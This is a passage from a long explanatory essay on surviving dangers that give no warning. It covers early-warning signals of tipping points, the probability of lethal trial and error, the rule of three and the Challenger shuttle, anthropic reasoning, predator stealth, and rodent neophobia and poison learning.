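The result is correct but weaker than the paper's title suggests. A list of states with a response for each counts as a model, even if it contains nothing about why the responses work. The theorem also defines success as a constant outcome, which is odd when survival is at stake, because a mouse that every cat catches meets that definition. For the mouse to survive, its list has to contain the right responses, and the theorem doesn't cover how they got there. An animal can fill in the list from its own experience if the harm is mild, as a kitten does after a small burn, but not if the danger kills on the first encounter.

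### Slowing down before a collapse

The way some systems recover from small disturbances changes as they approach a collapse, even when their average state has hardly changed. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the evidence for this warning sign in lakes, fish stocks, the climate and the brain. These systems can shift abruptly to another state when a slow change in conditions pushes them past a threshold.

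In the standard case, which mathematicians call a fold bifurcation, the system has a stable equilibrium and an unstable one that marks the edge of safety. As conditions worsen, the two move closer together. When they meet, the stable equilibrium disappears and the system moves to a distant state. Before that happens, the pull towards the stable equilibrium weakens, and the system takes longer to recover from every small push. This is called critical slowing down.

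The effect is easy to calculate for a system that a force pulls back to equilibrium at rate λ while random noise of size σ shakes it. The pull reduces the variance V of its position at a rate of 2λV, and the noise adds to it at a rate of σ². The two balance when

V = σ²/(2λ).

The pull also shrinks any displacement to exp(−λ dt) times its size in the time dt between successive observations. Because the new noise is independent of the old, this factor is also the correlation between those observations, or autocorrelation.

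Take σ = 1 and dt = 1, and let λ fall from 1 to 0.1. The variance rises from 0.5 to 5, and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer would see wider and slower swings, although the noise is the same as before. (Scheffer and colleagues use a version in which the shocks come at intervals, and there the same change in λ raises the variance from about 1.2 to 5.5.)

How early the warning comes is another matter. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, give the rule that, close to a fold, λ is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. If this rule held all the way from λ = 1, the figures would be:

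| Distance left to the threshold | λ | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 5.00 | 0.90 |

Halfway to the threshold, the increase in variance is modest and would be hard to detect in a short record. Most of the increase comes in the last tenth of the distance, and by then a random disturbance may already have pushed the system past the threshold.

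Scheffer and colleagues point out that an experimenter can also test for slowing down safely, by giving the system a very small push and timing its recovery. Only the recovery rate close to equilibrium matters, so the push can be far too small to cause a collapse. Trial and error in Ashby's sense does not use recovery time, because the homeostat's switches respond to how far a magnet has swung.

Experiments give the best evidence that slowing down occurs in living systems. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes laboratory populations of yeast and of cyanobacteria that recovered more slowly as the experimenters brought them nearer to collapse. In a larger experiment, ecologists added a predator to a lake, left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison, and found warning signals in the first lake before its food web shifted.

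The historical evidence is more doubtful. Scheffer and colleagues cite a study of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, which found that autocorrelation had increased before every one. But according to Boettiger and colleagues, Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no slowing down when they examined 25 abrupt changes during the last ice age, though a later analysis disputes this. Choosing records because they end in a collapse may also make the method look better than it is. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance and found that the usual statistics gave false alarms more often than they should.

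### Shocks, bad luck and fast change

A single large shock can push a system past its tipping point while λ stays at 1. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, describe a coral reef that bleaches in one spell of exceptional heat and a forest that burns down in a megafire. The reef's earlier fluctuations contain no information about the heat, because the heat comes from outside the reef. A weather forecast might predict it, so the absence of slowing down doesn't prove that the event was unforeseeable.

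Many small shocks can also cause a collapse, without any large one, if they happen to push the same way. Drake, an ecologist, had suggested that such collapses might also be predictable, because variance and autocorrelation tend to increase just before them. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) tested this idea on a simulated system with only one stable state, so it could not collapse. They selected runs in which the system strayed about 3.6 standard deviations from equilibrium, and found that variance and autocorrelation tended to increase before these harmless excursions too.

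They explained the pattern with a result from probability theory. The average wait for an excursion of size L grows roughly as exp(L²/σ²), but its duration grows only as log(L/σ). Going from L = 2σ to L = 4σ makes the wait about 160,000 times longer and the excursion only twice as long. The system therefore stays near equilibrium for a long time and then leaves quickly. The statistics increase because the departure is already under way, so there is little time left to act.

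Conditions can also change too fast for the system to keep up. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, analysed a simple model in which the equilibrium moves at a steady speed r. The system follows with a lag that settles at r/λ, where λ is the rate at which the system returns to equilibrium. It survives as long as this lag is less than R, the distance from the equilibrium to the edge of safety.

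With λ = 1 and R = 2, an equilibrium that moves at speed 1 leaves the system a steady 1 unit behind, which is safe. At speed 3, the lag would settle at 3 units, but the system reaches the edge at 2 units after a time of about 1.1. The recovery rate is the same in both cases, so if we add a little noise, the variance and autocorrelation of the fluctuations don't distinguish them.

The growing lag still provides a warning here, but to use it, an observer has to know where the equilibrium is now and how far away the edge is. Du Plessis and colleagues discuss forecasts that track the system's distance from a moving threshold in this way. These can be accurate, but they depend on a reliable model of the process and on knowing how conditions will change. Measurements near equilibrium aren't a safe substitute. In one example from Ashwin and colleagues, the pull toward equilibrium weakens as the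 system moves away from it, and a calculation that ignores this overestimates the highest safe speed by a factor of four, even with the correct distance to the edge.

### False alarms and misses

Even when a collapse does follow slowing down, someone has to decide how large an increase should count as an alarm. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) defines a warning as a yes-or-no prediction that a collapse will begin within a fixed time. Without a time limit, nobody could show that the prediction was wrong. The threshold for an alarm can be set so high that the method never predicts a collapse, which avoids false alarms but misses every collapse, or so low that it always predicts one. The useful settings are in between, and a good method has a setting that produces few false alarms and few misses.

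The false-alarm and miss rates of these methods therefore depend on the setting, the time limit and the set of cases, as Du Plessis and colleagues note. They also list the requirements for slowing down to work as a predictor: a stable equilibrium that is gradually losing its stability, weak and simple noise, plenty of good data, and conditions that change slowly in a consistent direction. If any of these requirements is not met, the method can produce false alarms or misses, and it is often unclear how to check whether they are met.

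Increasing noise is a common cause of false warnings. In the calculation above, raising σ from 1 to about 3.2 while λ stays at 1 also increases the variance from 0.5 to 5, although the system is no closer to any threshold. The autocorrelation stays at 0.37, so in this simple case an observer who checks both figures can distinguish more noise from an approaching threshold. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes think that many ecological monitoring programmes now face noise that is increasing with climate variability, and advise estimating the recovery rate more directly. They also warn that the signal can reverse. In some models, worsening conditions make the safe region narrower and its sides steeper, so the system recovers faster and its fluctuations shrink before it collapses.

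Detecting a warning also takes a lot of data. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report a guideline of at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation, and detecting a trend takes many such estimates. An ecologist who has monitored a lake for years may have enough data, but an animal walking towards a danger for the first time usually doesn't.

Machine learning has improved the results. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) tested a neural network that detects flickering, meaning rapid jumps back and forth between two states, which can come before a permanent shift. It compared the network with a simple measure of variance on six simulated systems that were not in its training data. In difficult cases where variance rose without any flickering, the variance measure typically gave a false alarm. The network was better at telling these cases from real flickering in all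 six systems. Networks like this can also give earlier warning than slowing down does, according to Du Plessis and colleagues, but they still tend to raise false alarms in cases unlike their training data, which is a serious weakness when the danger is new.

A method with low error rates can also give mostly false alarms when collapses are rare. For example, a method might catch 90 per cent of approaching collapses and give a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet periods. If one period in 100 comes before a collapse, then 1,000 periods contain 10 collapses, and the method catches 9 of them. It also gives 99 false alarms in the other 990 periods, so only one alarm in twelve is real.

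Boettiger and colleagues argue that many false alarms may be acceptable if a missed collapse would do more harm. If one alarm in twelve is real and the precaution works, acting on every alarm is worthwhile when a collapse would do more than twelve times as much harm as taking the precaution once. A mouse that loses a minute's feeding each time it runs to its hole easily meets this condition.

### A boundary that leaves no trace

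Slowing down occurs because the threshold affects the system's behaviour before the system crosses it. Ecologists often picture this as a ball in a valley whose slopes get gentler as the valley wears away. Hastings and Wysham (2010) argued in *Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems Can Occur with No Warning* that many ecological systems have no smooth landscape of this kind and so will not show the usual signals.

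They supported this with computer models. One contained three species in a food chain, spread over six patches of habitat, with populations that fluctuated chaotically but persisted. A small increase in environmental variability wiped out the top predator. According to Boettiger and colleagues, neither the variance nor the skewness of any population had changed as the system approached that point. The models show that a system can collapse without the usual signals. It is harder to establish how many real ecosystems behave like this, and Boettiger and colleagues cite later work in which the direction of the random pushes mattered more than the kind of randomness.

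Ashwin and colleagues' model shows the extreme case. Inside the radius R, the system follows one simple rule that does not include R. Two such systems, with edges at 2 and 20, will move identically under the same pushes until they pass 2. Ashby's relay is this type of boundary because it has no effect on the magnets until they reach the special state.

No method of analysis can find such a boundary from the system's movements on the safe side. Any record that stays within 2 units of equilibrium is exactly as probable if the boundary is at 2 as if it is at 20, so the record isn't evidence for either. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would smaller pushes. The record only rules out a boundary at distances the system has already reached and survived. To locate the boundary without crossing it, an observer needs information from another source, such as the relay's wiring diagram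 or the wreck of an identical machine.

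## The arithmetic of trials that can kill

A learner that gets no warning may still, by luck, find a behavior that works before it makes a fatal trial. Elementary probability gives the chance of this.

Suppose that every trial succeeds with probability s, kills with probability d, and otherwise leaves the learner alive and no better off, so that it tries again at the same odds. Let W be the chance that it succeeds before it dies. It may succeed at once, with probability s. Or the first trial may change nothing, with probability 1 − s − d, and then its chance is W again. So

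W = s + (1 − s − d)W, which gives W = s/(s + d).

A learner's chance depends only on the ratio of s to d. A learner with s = 0.1 and d = 0.01 has the same chance as one with s = 0.001 and d = 0.0001, although the second search takes a hundred times longer on average.

### Ashby's long searches, with deaths included

In Ashby's calculation for a setting that must suit N environments at once, s is 1 in 10^N, and the search takes 1/s trials on average. He left out deaths. If they are possible, the search ends at the first success or the first death, after 1/(s + d) trials on average. With d at one in a thousand, the results are:

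| Environments (N) | s | Average trials if nothing kills | Average trials until success or death | Chance of success before death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 | 91 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 909 | 0.09 |

The same hazard hardly matters in an easy problem but usually kills the system in a hard one. Ashby calculated that adapting to twenty environments would take 3.2 billion centuries at about ten trials a second. At that rate, this hazard would kill the system in under two minutes on average.

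Ashby thought that a system could make up for a slightly long search by acting faster. That doesn't help here, because W contains no time. (It does help where the danger grows with time, as it does for a falling plane.)

His main remedy, splitting the search into parts, works much better. He imagined watching passing cars for number plates ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The wait is about ten billion cars if ten consecutive cars must show the digits in order, but only about a hundred if the watcher can find a 0, then wait for a 1, and so on. (Ashby said fifty, but each digit takes ten cars on average.) A system that could deal with its environments one at a time, keeping each adaptation while it looked for the next, would have probability (0.1/0.101)^N of adapting to all N before it died. For four environments that is 0.96 instead of 0.09. The homeostat can't do this, because it doesn't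 keep its old adaptations.

### Memory and clustered hazards

The formula assumes that trials are independent, so it doesn't cover a learner that remembers what it has tried. Suppose G settings always work, L always kill and the rest do nothing. A learner that never repeats a setting that did nothing will finish sooner, but it is no safer, because its chance of finding a working setting before a lethal one is G/(G + L) either way. Avoiding repeats makes the learner safer only if the remaining settings can also kill. With 1,000 settings, one of which works, and a one in a thousand risk of death in every failed trial, avoiding repeats raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.63.

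Remembering successes helps more, because a homeostat that starts afresh has to search again after every change. If it has a 0.99 chance of surviving each search, it has only about an even chance of surviving 70 searches.

A learner can also use the trials it survived to guess about actions it hasn't tried, as a burnt kitten may keep away from a stove. Ashby's definition of trial and error excludes such guesses. They work as long as similar actions have similar results, but at a lethal discontinuity an action can kill the learner even though it is similar to one the learner survived.

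Hazards may also cluster. Suppose trials are harmless on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day each trial has a one in ten chance of killing the learner. The average risk is still one in a thousand per trial, and if the risk were the same every day, a learner would have a 98 per cent chance of surviving 20 trials. If it makes all 20 on the bad day, its chance of surviving is 12 per cent.

### What a record without deaths can show

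A learner seldom knows d, but it does know that it has survived n trials. The chance of surviving n trials is (1 − d)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when d is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If d were higher, the chance of surviving all n trials would be less than 5 per cent, so statisticians call 3/n the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for d. The statistician Hanley set out this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who may otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

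After 100 clean trials the limit is 3 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The rule also applies to subgroups, which matters when hazards cluster. A learner with 3,000 clean trials, only 30 of them at night, has a limit of 10 per cent for night trials.

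The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger was destroyed in January 1986. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 8 per flight. NASA managers believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, a figure that would have taken about 300,000 safe flights to support. According to the space news site collectSPACE, a later NASA study put the real risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. At those odds, the chance of 24 safe flights was about 7 per cent.

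In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that officials took each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

Feynman also argued that if failure was not extremely rare, flights should have shown troubles and near failures, and they had. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case a third of the way through the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode, and that any erosion meant something was wrong. Near misses like these can reveal a danger long before a count of deaths would, but there may be none before a lethal discontinuity.

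### Only survivors can look back

Every learner that consults its own record finds that it has survived. Some researchers who study human extinction think that this makes such records misleading. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, imagined a huge volcanic eruption that has an even chance of happening in any million years and that humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving. Half of all possible histories of that length contain an eruption, but among those with survivors the share is only

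(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11.

The true probability is 5.5 times the estimate from survivors' histories. If nobody survives an event, the observed rate is always zero, and Ćirković and colleagues would put no confidence in it. Tegmark and Bostrom had similarly argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that our survival doesn't seem to rule out that catastrophes sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years and that the Earth has been very lucky.

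Thomas (2024) gives what looks like the right reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. The volcano calculation uses a known rate to work out what survivors will see, whereas a learner must infer the rate from a record. The length of the record is itself evidence, because long survival is unlikely if the rate is high. Humanity would have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of surviving 22 such periods if the rate were 1/2, and about a 15 per cent chance if it were 1/11. Survivors who find eruptions in 1/11 of a long series of periods should therefore conclude that the rate is close to 1/11. Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when those chances affect how many people exist, and he expects some philosophers to dispute this.

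The same reasoning applies to trials. Put 1,000 learners in a harsh environment (d = 0.2) and another 1,000 in a mild one (d = 0.01). After 24 trials, about 5 are alive in the harsh environment and 786 in the mild one. A survivor that doesn't know which environment it is in should be highly confident that it is in the mild one. The five in the harsh environment will be wrong, and nothing in their records could correct them. The 95 per cent confidence in the rule of three applies to all the learners that started, including those that died.

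Selection does spoil the evidence when somebody picks out survivors and then counts how many of them have died. In Thomas's example, a man looks for centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he would have found the same with any diet. If he had picked the same people at random when they were young and they had all lived to 100, their survival would have been good evidence.

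### Russell's chicken

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, gave the example of a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck instead. Russell still held, in the chapter *On Induction*, that the more often two things have occurred together without exception, the more likely they are to do so next time, although this never becomes certain.

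He added that a probability is always relative to the data. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, can soundly conclude that all swans are probably white, even though some are black. Learning that colour varies a lot within animal species would be new data, which would change the probability without showing that the earlier estimate was wrong. By this standard, the chicken is reasonable to expect food each day, even though it is wrong on the day it is killed.

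The chicken goes wrong when it infers from "he has fed me every day so far" that the danger is small and the same every day. The rule of three also assumes that the risk is constant. If the man is fattening the chicken for the table, every meal brings its death closer. Russian roulette works the same way if nobody spins the cylinder between shots. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk is 1/6 on the first shot, 1/5 on the second and certain death on the sixth. In both cases, the danger grows as the safe record gets longer. To judge the danger, the chicken needs to know why the man keeps chickens, which it can't learn from more feedings.

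Even if the danger were the same every day, the record would be poor evidence for a long life. After 100 days of food, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the daily risk of death is about 3 per cent, and at that rate the chance of dying in the next 100 days is about 95 per cent. For any n, a clean record of n trials is compatible with a 95 per cent chance of death in the next n.

### What copies can learn from the dead

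A population can keep searching after deaths that would end a single learner's search. Suppose identical learners take turns searching, and the first to succeed passes its setting on to the rest. Each search succeeds with probability s/(s + d), so on average d/s learners die before one succeeds. With four environments and d at one in a thousand, that average is ten, so about 90 of 100 learners would survive, compared with about nine if each had to search alone.

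One wrecked homeostat can also provide enough information to protect every other machine with the same relay and spring, if somebody saw where the magnet was when the spring let go. A homeostat can't take in a message, so that person must also work out what caused the wreck and alter the other machines before they reach the special state. Natural selection works without an observer, but it takes many more deaths. The copies must also not all take the same risk together, because if 100 copies all try a lethal setting at once, none is left to use the information.

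A pooled record is also much better for estimating risk, because it includes the failures. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. If the flights are treated as independent trials, this record puts the failure rate between about 3.4 and 4.9 per cent, whereas the shuttle's 24 clean flights were consistent with any rate from zero to 12 per cent. But it is hard to decide which cases are similar enough to pool. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials argued that figures for unmanned rockets didn't apply to a manned vehicle.

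The shuttle programme learned mainly from its losses. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, recalculated the risk at various points in the programme's history and found that it fell in steps. It barely improved over the first 25 flights, and fell significantly only after the Challenger and Columbia accidents exposed the causes. By the end it was almost ten times lower. Hamlin made these estimates with thirty years of hindsight, so they show risk that the early flights had not revealed to the people running them.

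### Known and unknown hazards

A learner that refused every risk would never eat, but one that knows s and d can work out which risks are worth taking. Searching is worthwhile if the gain from success, divided by the loss from death, is greater than d/s. In the table above, the gain must exceed a hundredth of the loss with one environment and ten times the loss with four. Doing nothing may also be fatal, so an autopilot in a plane that is already rolling over does better to search, even with a 9 per cent chance of success.

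People can often measure a hazard by testing where failure doesn't kill anyone. Feynman noted that the shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, many of them on test stands, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Only three of those failures came in the second half of the running time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. For a 500-second mission, that gives planners a rough but usable risk estimate of about 1 in 500 per engine.

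A learner that can measure an unknown hazard only by taking the risk may die before it has finished measuring. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate per trial, d, is below one in a thousand, it must survive about 3,000 trials. If d is exactly one in a thousand, it has a 5 per cent chance of surviving that many. For the learner to have a 90 per cent chance, d would have to be about 28 times lower than one in a thousand.

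## How predators, traps and poisons remove the warning

A hunter does better if its prey gets no warning. Ashby gave three examples when he argued that animals fail in the same environments as the homeostat. A stalking cat keeps the landscape looking peaceful for as long as it can, then makes it deadly as suddenly as it can. He also asked readers to consider what makes a trap successful, and noted that people who poison vermin must make the first dose lethal. Later research supports him on the value of concealment. But most of the stalks that biologists have filmed with cameras on cats' collars failed, and some of the most effective rat poisons don't have to kill with the first dose.

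### The image of an approaching predator

An animal that sees a predator coming can use its distance, its speed and the growth of its image as warnings. An object of width w at distance d fills an angle of about w/d radians, and if it approaches head-on at speed v, the angle grows at about wv/d² radians a second. If a cat 20 centimetres across creeps forward at 0.1 metres a second, its image grows by about 0.01 degrees a second at 10 metres and 0.3 at 2 metres. If the cat then leaps at 5 metres a second, its image suddenly grows fifty times as fast.

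Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives d/v, the time until contact if the speed stays the same. When the cat is 2 metres away, this time is 20 seconds if it is creeping and 0.4 seconds if it is leaping. A slow approach makes the cat harder to notice and makes the danger look remote even to an animal that has noticed it. If the cat freezes, its image stops growing.

*Can we use antipredator behavior theory to predict wildlife responses* describes a model of escape in which prey estimate the chance of attack from how close the predator has come since they noticed it and from its speed relative to their own top speed. Such prey would judge a slow predator less dangerous than a fast one at the same distance, and would be wrong if the slow one were about to leap.

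Cover hides the predator from its prey. Lions and cheetahs use it to get close before a short chase, according to *Reactive anti-predator behavioral strategy shaped by predator characteristics*, whereas wild dogs and hyenas run their prey down, sometimes over several kilometres, and need surprise less. Ambush predators wait for prey to come to them. Puff adders, scorpionfish and ghost mantids do this while blending in or looking like something else, according to *Multiple hunting displays in wild broadclub cuttlefish* (How, van den Berg and colleagues, 2025).

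A predator that has to cross open ground is more likely to be noticed, because movement spoils most camouflage. *Stealth and deception* (Santon, Troscianko and colleagues, 2025) lists some ways around this. Hoverflies, dragonflies and falcons can fly so that their image moves across the prey's eye in the same way as the background, and vine snakes sway like plants in the wind as they advance. However, evidence from the wild is scarce, and few studies have tested whether a moving predator's camouflage works on real prey.

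### The stripes of the broadclub cuttlefish

Santon and colleagues ran such a test on the broadclub cuttlefish. As it closes in on a crab, the cuttlefish turns its head white, stretches six arms forward in a cone and holds the other two out to the sides. It then passes dark stripes down its head and arms until it strikes. Crabs see little detail but are good at detecting looming objects. *Dynamic Skin Patterns in Cephalopods* (2017) had suggested that the stripes' downward movement might mask the growth of the cuttlefish's outline.

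For the laboratory part, the researchers collected 55 shore crabs near Bristol. They glued a magnet to each crab's back and used it to hold the crab over a polystyrene ball floating on air, so that the crab could walk in place. On a screen in front of the crab, an ellipse grew for ten seconds until it was about 74 degrees wide and 53 degrees high. The ellipse was plain, had stationary stripes or had stripes that moved downwards, and it came in five levels of contrast with the background. Every crab saw every version in random order, as well as a blank screen to measure how often crabs startled at nothing. Someone who didn't know which version was showing recorded whether the crab reacted, for example by freezing, bolting or tucking in its legs.

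At high contrast, the crabs were less likely to react to the ellipse with moving stripes than to either of the other ellipses. One of those had stationary stripes, which shows that the stripes had to move to have this effect.

In Indonesia, the team filmed 28 hunts for tethered crabs by at least 17 wild cuttlefish. On average, a cuttlefish covered the first 58 per cent of the distance quickly. It began the stripes about a metre from the crab, then approached at about 8 centimetres a second. The stripes averaged 2.2 a second, and the rate rose by about 0.5 a second for every extra 6 centimetres a second of approach speed. This fits the masking explanation, since a faster approach makes the image grow faster, which requires more masking.

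The researchers also filmed hunts from close to the crab's position and ran the footage through a computer model of crab vision. They compared eight striped hunts with eight in which the cuttlefish held the same posture but turned a plain olive green. The striped hunts produced nine times as much net movement. The model also scored how closely the movement followed a single direction, from 0 (no common direction) to 1 (perfect alignment). The plain hunts scored 0.09 and the striped ones 0.56. An approaching object normally makes edges spread outwards in all directions, and the stripes swamped that pattern with downward movement.

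Santon and colleagues did not measure whether the stripes help cuttlefish catch more crabs. British shore crabs have probably never met a predator with moving stripes, and the crabs that live alongside this cuttlefish may have evolved a defence. The stripes on the screen also moved at 4 a second, nearly twice the average rate in the wild.

Still, the result changes how we should read Ashby's first example. The predator approaches gradually, like a kitten walking towards a fire. At 8 centimetres a second, it takes about twelve seconds to cover the last metre, which is plenty of time for a crab to run. The attack is sudden for the crab only because the stripes hide the approach.

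### Vigilance and early flight

Prey can get some of the warning back by looking up more often and leaving sooner. Both take time away from feeding.

*Contagious fear* explains that birds in larger flocks generally detect predators earlier while each bird spends more of its time feeding. Suppose a lone bird has its head up to watch for predators 20 per cent of the time. If ten birds each look up half as often, and independently, at least one has its head up 65 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65. The others benefit only if they notice when the bird that is looking up takes off.

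Biologists measure how early prey flee by the flight initiation distance, the distance between predator and prey when the prey begins to escape. According to *Phi Index*, an animal may die if it flees too late or lose food or a mate if it flees too early. Optimal escape theory therefore predicts that prey will flee at the distance where the risk of staying equals what they would lose by leaving.

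For example, suppose death is as bad for a bird as losing 10,000 minutes of feeding, and flying off loses it 10 minutes. It should leave when the risk of dying if it stays reaches 1 in 1,000. If death is certain when the predator reaches the bird, and the risk halves with every 5 metres between them, the bird should leave when the predator is about 50 metres away. If it is on a much better patch of food, where flying off loses it the equivalent of 100 minutes, it should wait until the predator is about 33 metres away. A tenfold increase in the loss shortens the distance by only a third, because the risk rises so steeply as the predator gets nearer.

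The distance at which real birds flee varies widely. In *Water body type and group size affect the flight initiation distance*, researchers approached waterbirds in Norway by boat. The birds took off when the boat was 145 metres away on average, but the distance ranged from 10 to 519 metres. Larger groups left earlier, and birds on lakes left at an average of 192 metres, compared with 123 metres on rivers. The researchers were not hunting the birds, so each flight was a false alarm that used energy.

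An animal watching a predator also can't give its full attention to anything else. *Birds Flush Early and Avoid the Rush* sets out the hypothesis that prey therefore flee soon after they notice a predator, so that they don't have to keep monitoring it. In an earlier study of 63 Australian bird species, most species took flight at greater distances when the person approaching them started from further away. Some correlation would appear even if the hypothesis were false, because the flight distance can't exceed the starting distance. Samia, Møller and Blumstein (2015), in *Brain size as a driver of avian escape strategy*, compared 96 species and found that brain mass, body size, habitat and group size predicted how birds escape, in the directions expected if evolution had favoured saving attention.

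Whatever its cause, early flight is a good defense against a slow stalk. A bird that leaves as soon as it sees a cat doesn't have to guess from the cat's speed when it will attack, but this works only if the bird sees the cat.

### How often cats succeed

Stalking is less reliable than the relay and spring, and many stalks end without a kill. *Feral Cats Are Better Killers in Open Habitats, Revealed by Animal-Borne Video* (McGregor, Legge and colleagues, 2015) reports 101 hunts and 32 kills in 89 hours of film from cameras on the collars of 13 feral cats in northern Australia. Arid Recovery's *Seeing the hunt through a feral cat's eyes* (2026) reports 68 kills in 169 attempts by 36 cats, a success rate of 40 per cent. *The use of point-of-view cameras (Kittycams) to quantify predation by colony cats* (2018) gives a rate of 44 per cent for stray cats in managed colonies. Among larger cats,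 *The Winner Takes it All* ranks tigers as the most successful on average and snow leopards and pumas as the least.

In the study by McGregor and colleagues, cats killed in 70 per cent of hunts when the prey was in the open, but in only 17 per cent when it was among dense grass or rocks. This is probably because an animal beside a tussock needs very little time to escape, so even a warning in the last half-second can be enough, while an animal on open ground needs a much earlier one. Knowing whether the cat had cover during its stalk did not improve predictions of hunting success. This fits poorly with Ashby's view that suddenness is essential to the whole process, although the sample was small and the study may have missed an effect.

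Arid Recovery also found that the cats adjusted their method to the prey. They stalked small mammals longest and always pounced on them, but rarely stalked insects, which were easy to catch once found. They seldom chased anything far. The effort they put into stalking mammals suggests that mammals often escape from a cat they notice in time.

A camera on a cat's neck doesn't show whether the prey noticed anything, and some failed hunts may be missed pounces. The success rates also leave out animals that left before the cat began to hunt, so prey probably survive more of their meetings with cats than the figures suggest. Even so, an animal that faces five hunts, each with a 30 per cent chance of death, has only a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all. A single hunt is still much less likely to kill than the spring.

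### Traps

A spring-loaded animal trap resembles his relay and spring much more closely. A rat can brush against the trigger without feeling anything, but pressing slightly harder kills it. The rat learns from light touches only that the object is harmless. To survive, it has to react to something other than harm, such as the trap's newness.

*A review of the current knowledge of rodent behaviour* (Clapperton, 2006) describes strong neophobia in brown rats that live around people. They avoid anything unfamiliar in a familiar place, which is one reason they are hard to trap. They fear new objects more than new food. They normally try a new food by the end of the first night, but may take several days to eat from a new container. In one experiment, captured rats ate more poisoned bait from a familiar container than ordinary food from a new one.

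Neophobia needs no information about the particular danger, because the rat avoids anything unfamiliar. This also keeps it away from many things that are safe, and the protection fades as new things become familiar. The advice Clapperton collected for people who put out poison includes leaving bait boxes permanently in place, covering them with material from the site and starting with harmless food. By the time the danger arrives, the rat, like Russell's chicken, has a long record of safe experience.

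Some rodents are less cautious. Laboratory rats have largely lost their neophobia, and brown rats on two New Zealand islands, cut off from people for many generations, appeared to have none. In Australia, wild mice readily walk into live-capture traps on the first night. One suggestion is that rats became wary through living with people, as the bolder ones died. That would explain the island rats, but they are only two populations.

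Individuals also differ, partly through experience. Some mice are "trap-shy" and others "trap-prone", and an animal caught in a live-capture trap can become either because it survives.

### Small first meals

Poison differs from a steel trap because an animal can take a little of it, and rats often do. In *The action of dicoumarol on laboratory and wild rats* (around 1950), Armour and Barnett explain that wild rats usually eat very little of an unfamiliar food at first. If it contains a fast poison, they soon feel ill and stop. Those that recover often refuse the bait entirely, which pest controllers call bait-shyness.

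Suppose 2 grams of a bait are enough to kill a rat. Laboratory rats in one study ate an average of 2.3 grams per meal, so a rat that ate normally would die from its first meal of the bait. A rat that nibbles half a gram takes a quarter of the fatal dose, is ill for a while and survives. Nibbling turns an all-or-nothing trial into a graded one, in which the illness from a small error serves as a warning.

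A rat can learn to avoid a poison by sampling it only if a range of doses makes it ill without killing it, and if the illness begins before it goes back for more. Ashby's remark about the first dose was therefore sound advice for the poisons he probably had in mind. Rat-catchers followed that advice by laying harmless bait until the rats were eating full meals before adding the poison.

### How a rat knows what to blame

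A rat that falls ill has recently seen, heard, smelled and eaten many things. To learn from the illness, it has to identify the food as the cause. *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) showed that rats have a strong bias that helps them do this.

In one experiment, when a rat licked a drinking spout, it got water with a slight taste of saccharin and also set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some rats ill with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

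The reversal rules out two simple explanations. If the taste had just been easier to notice, both groups would have avoided it more, and if illness had simply been a harsher punishment than shock, it would have produced stronger avoidance of everything.

But the experiment had no control groups, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Illness might have made rats wary of any strong taste for a time, and shock might have made them jumpy about lights and noises, even if they had not learned to link the events. Domjan and his student Miller found that both effects exist but are brief. The jumpiness was gone five minutes after the shock, and the wariness of tastes was gone six hours after the injection that made them ill.

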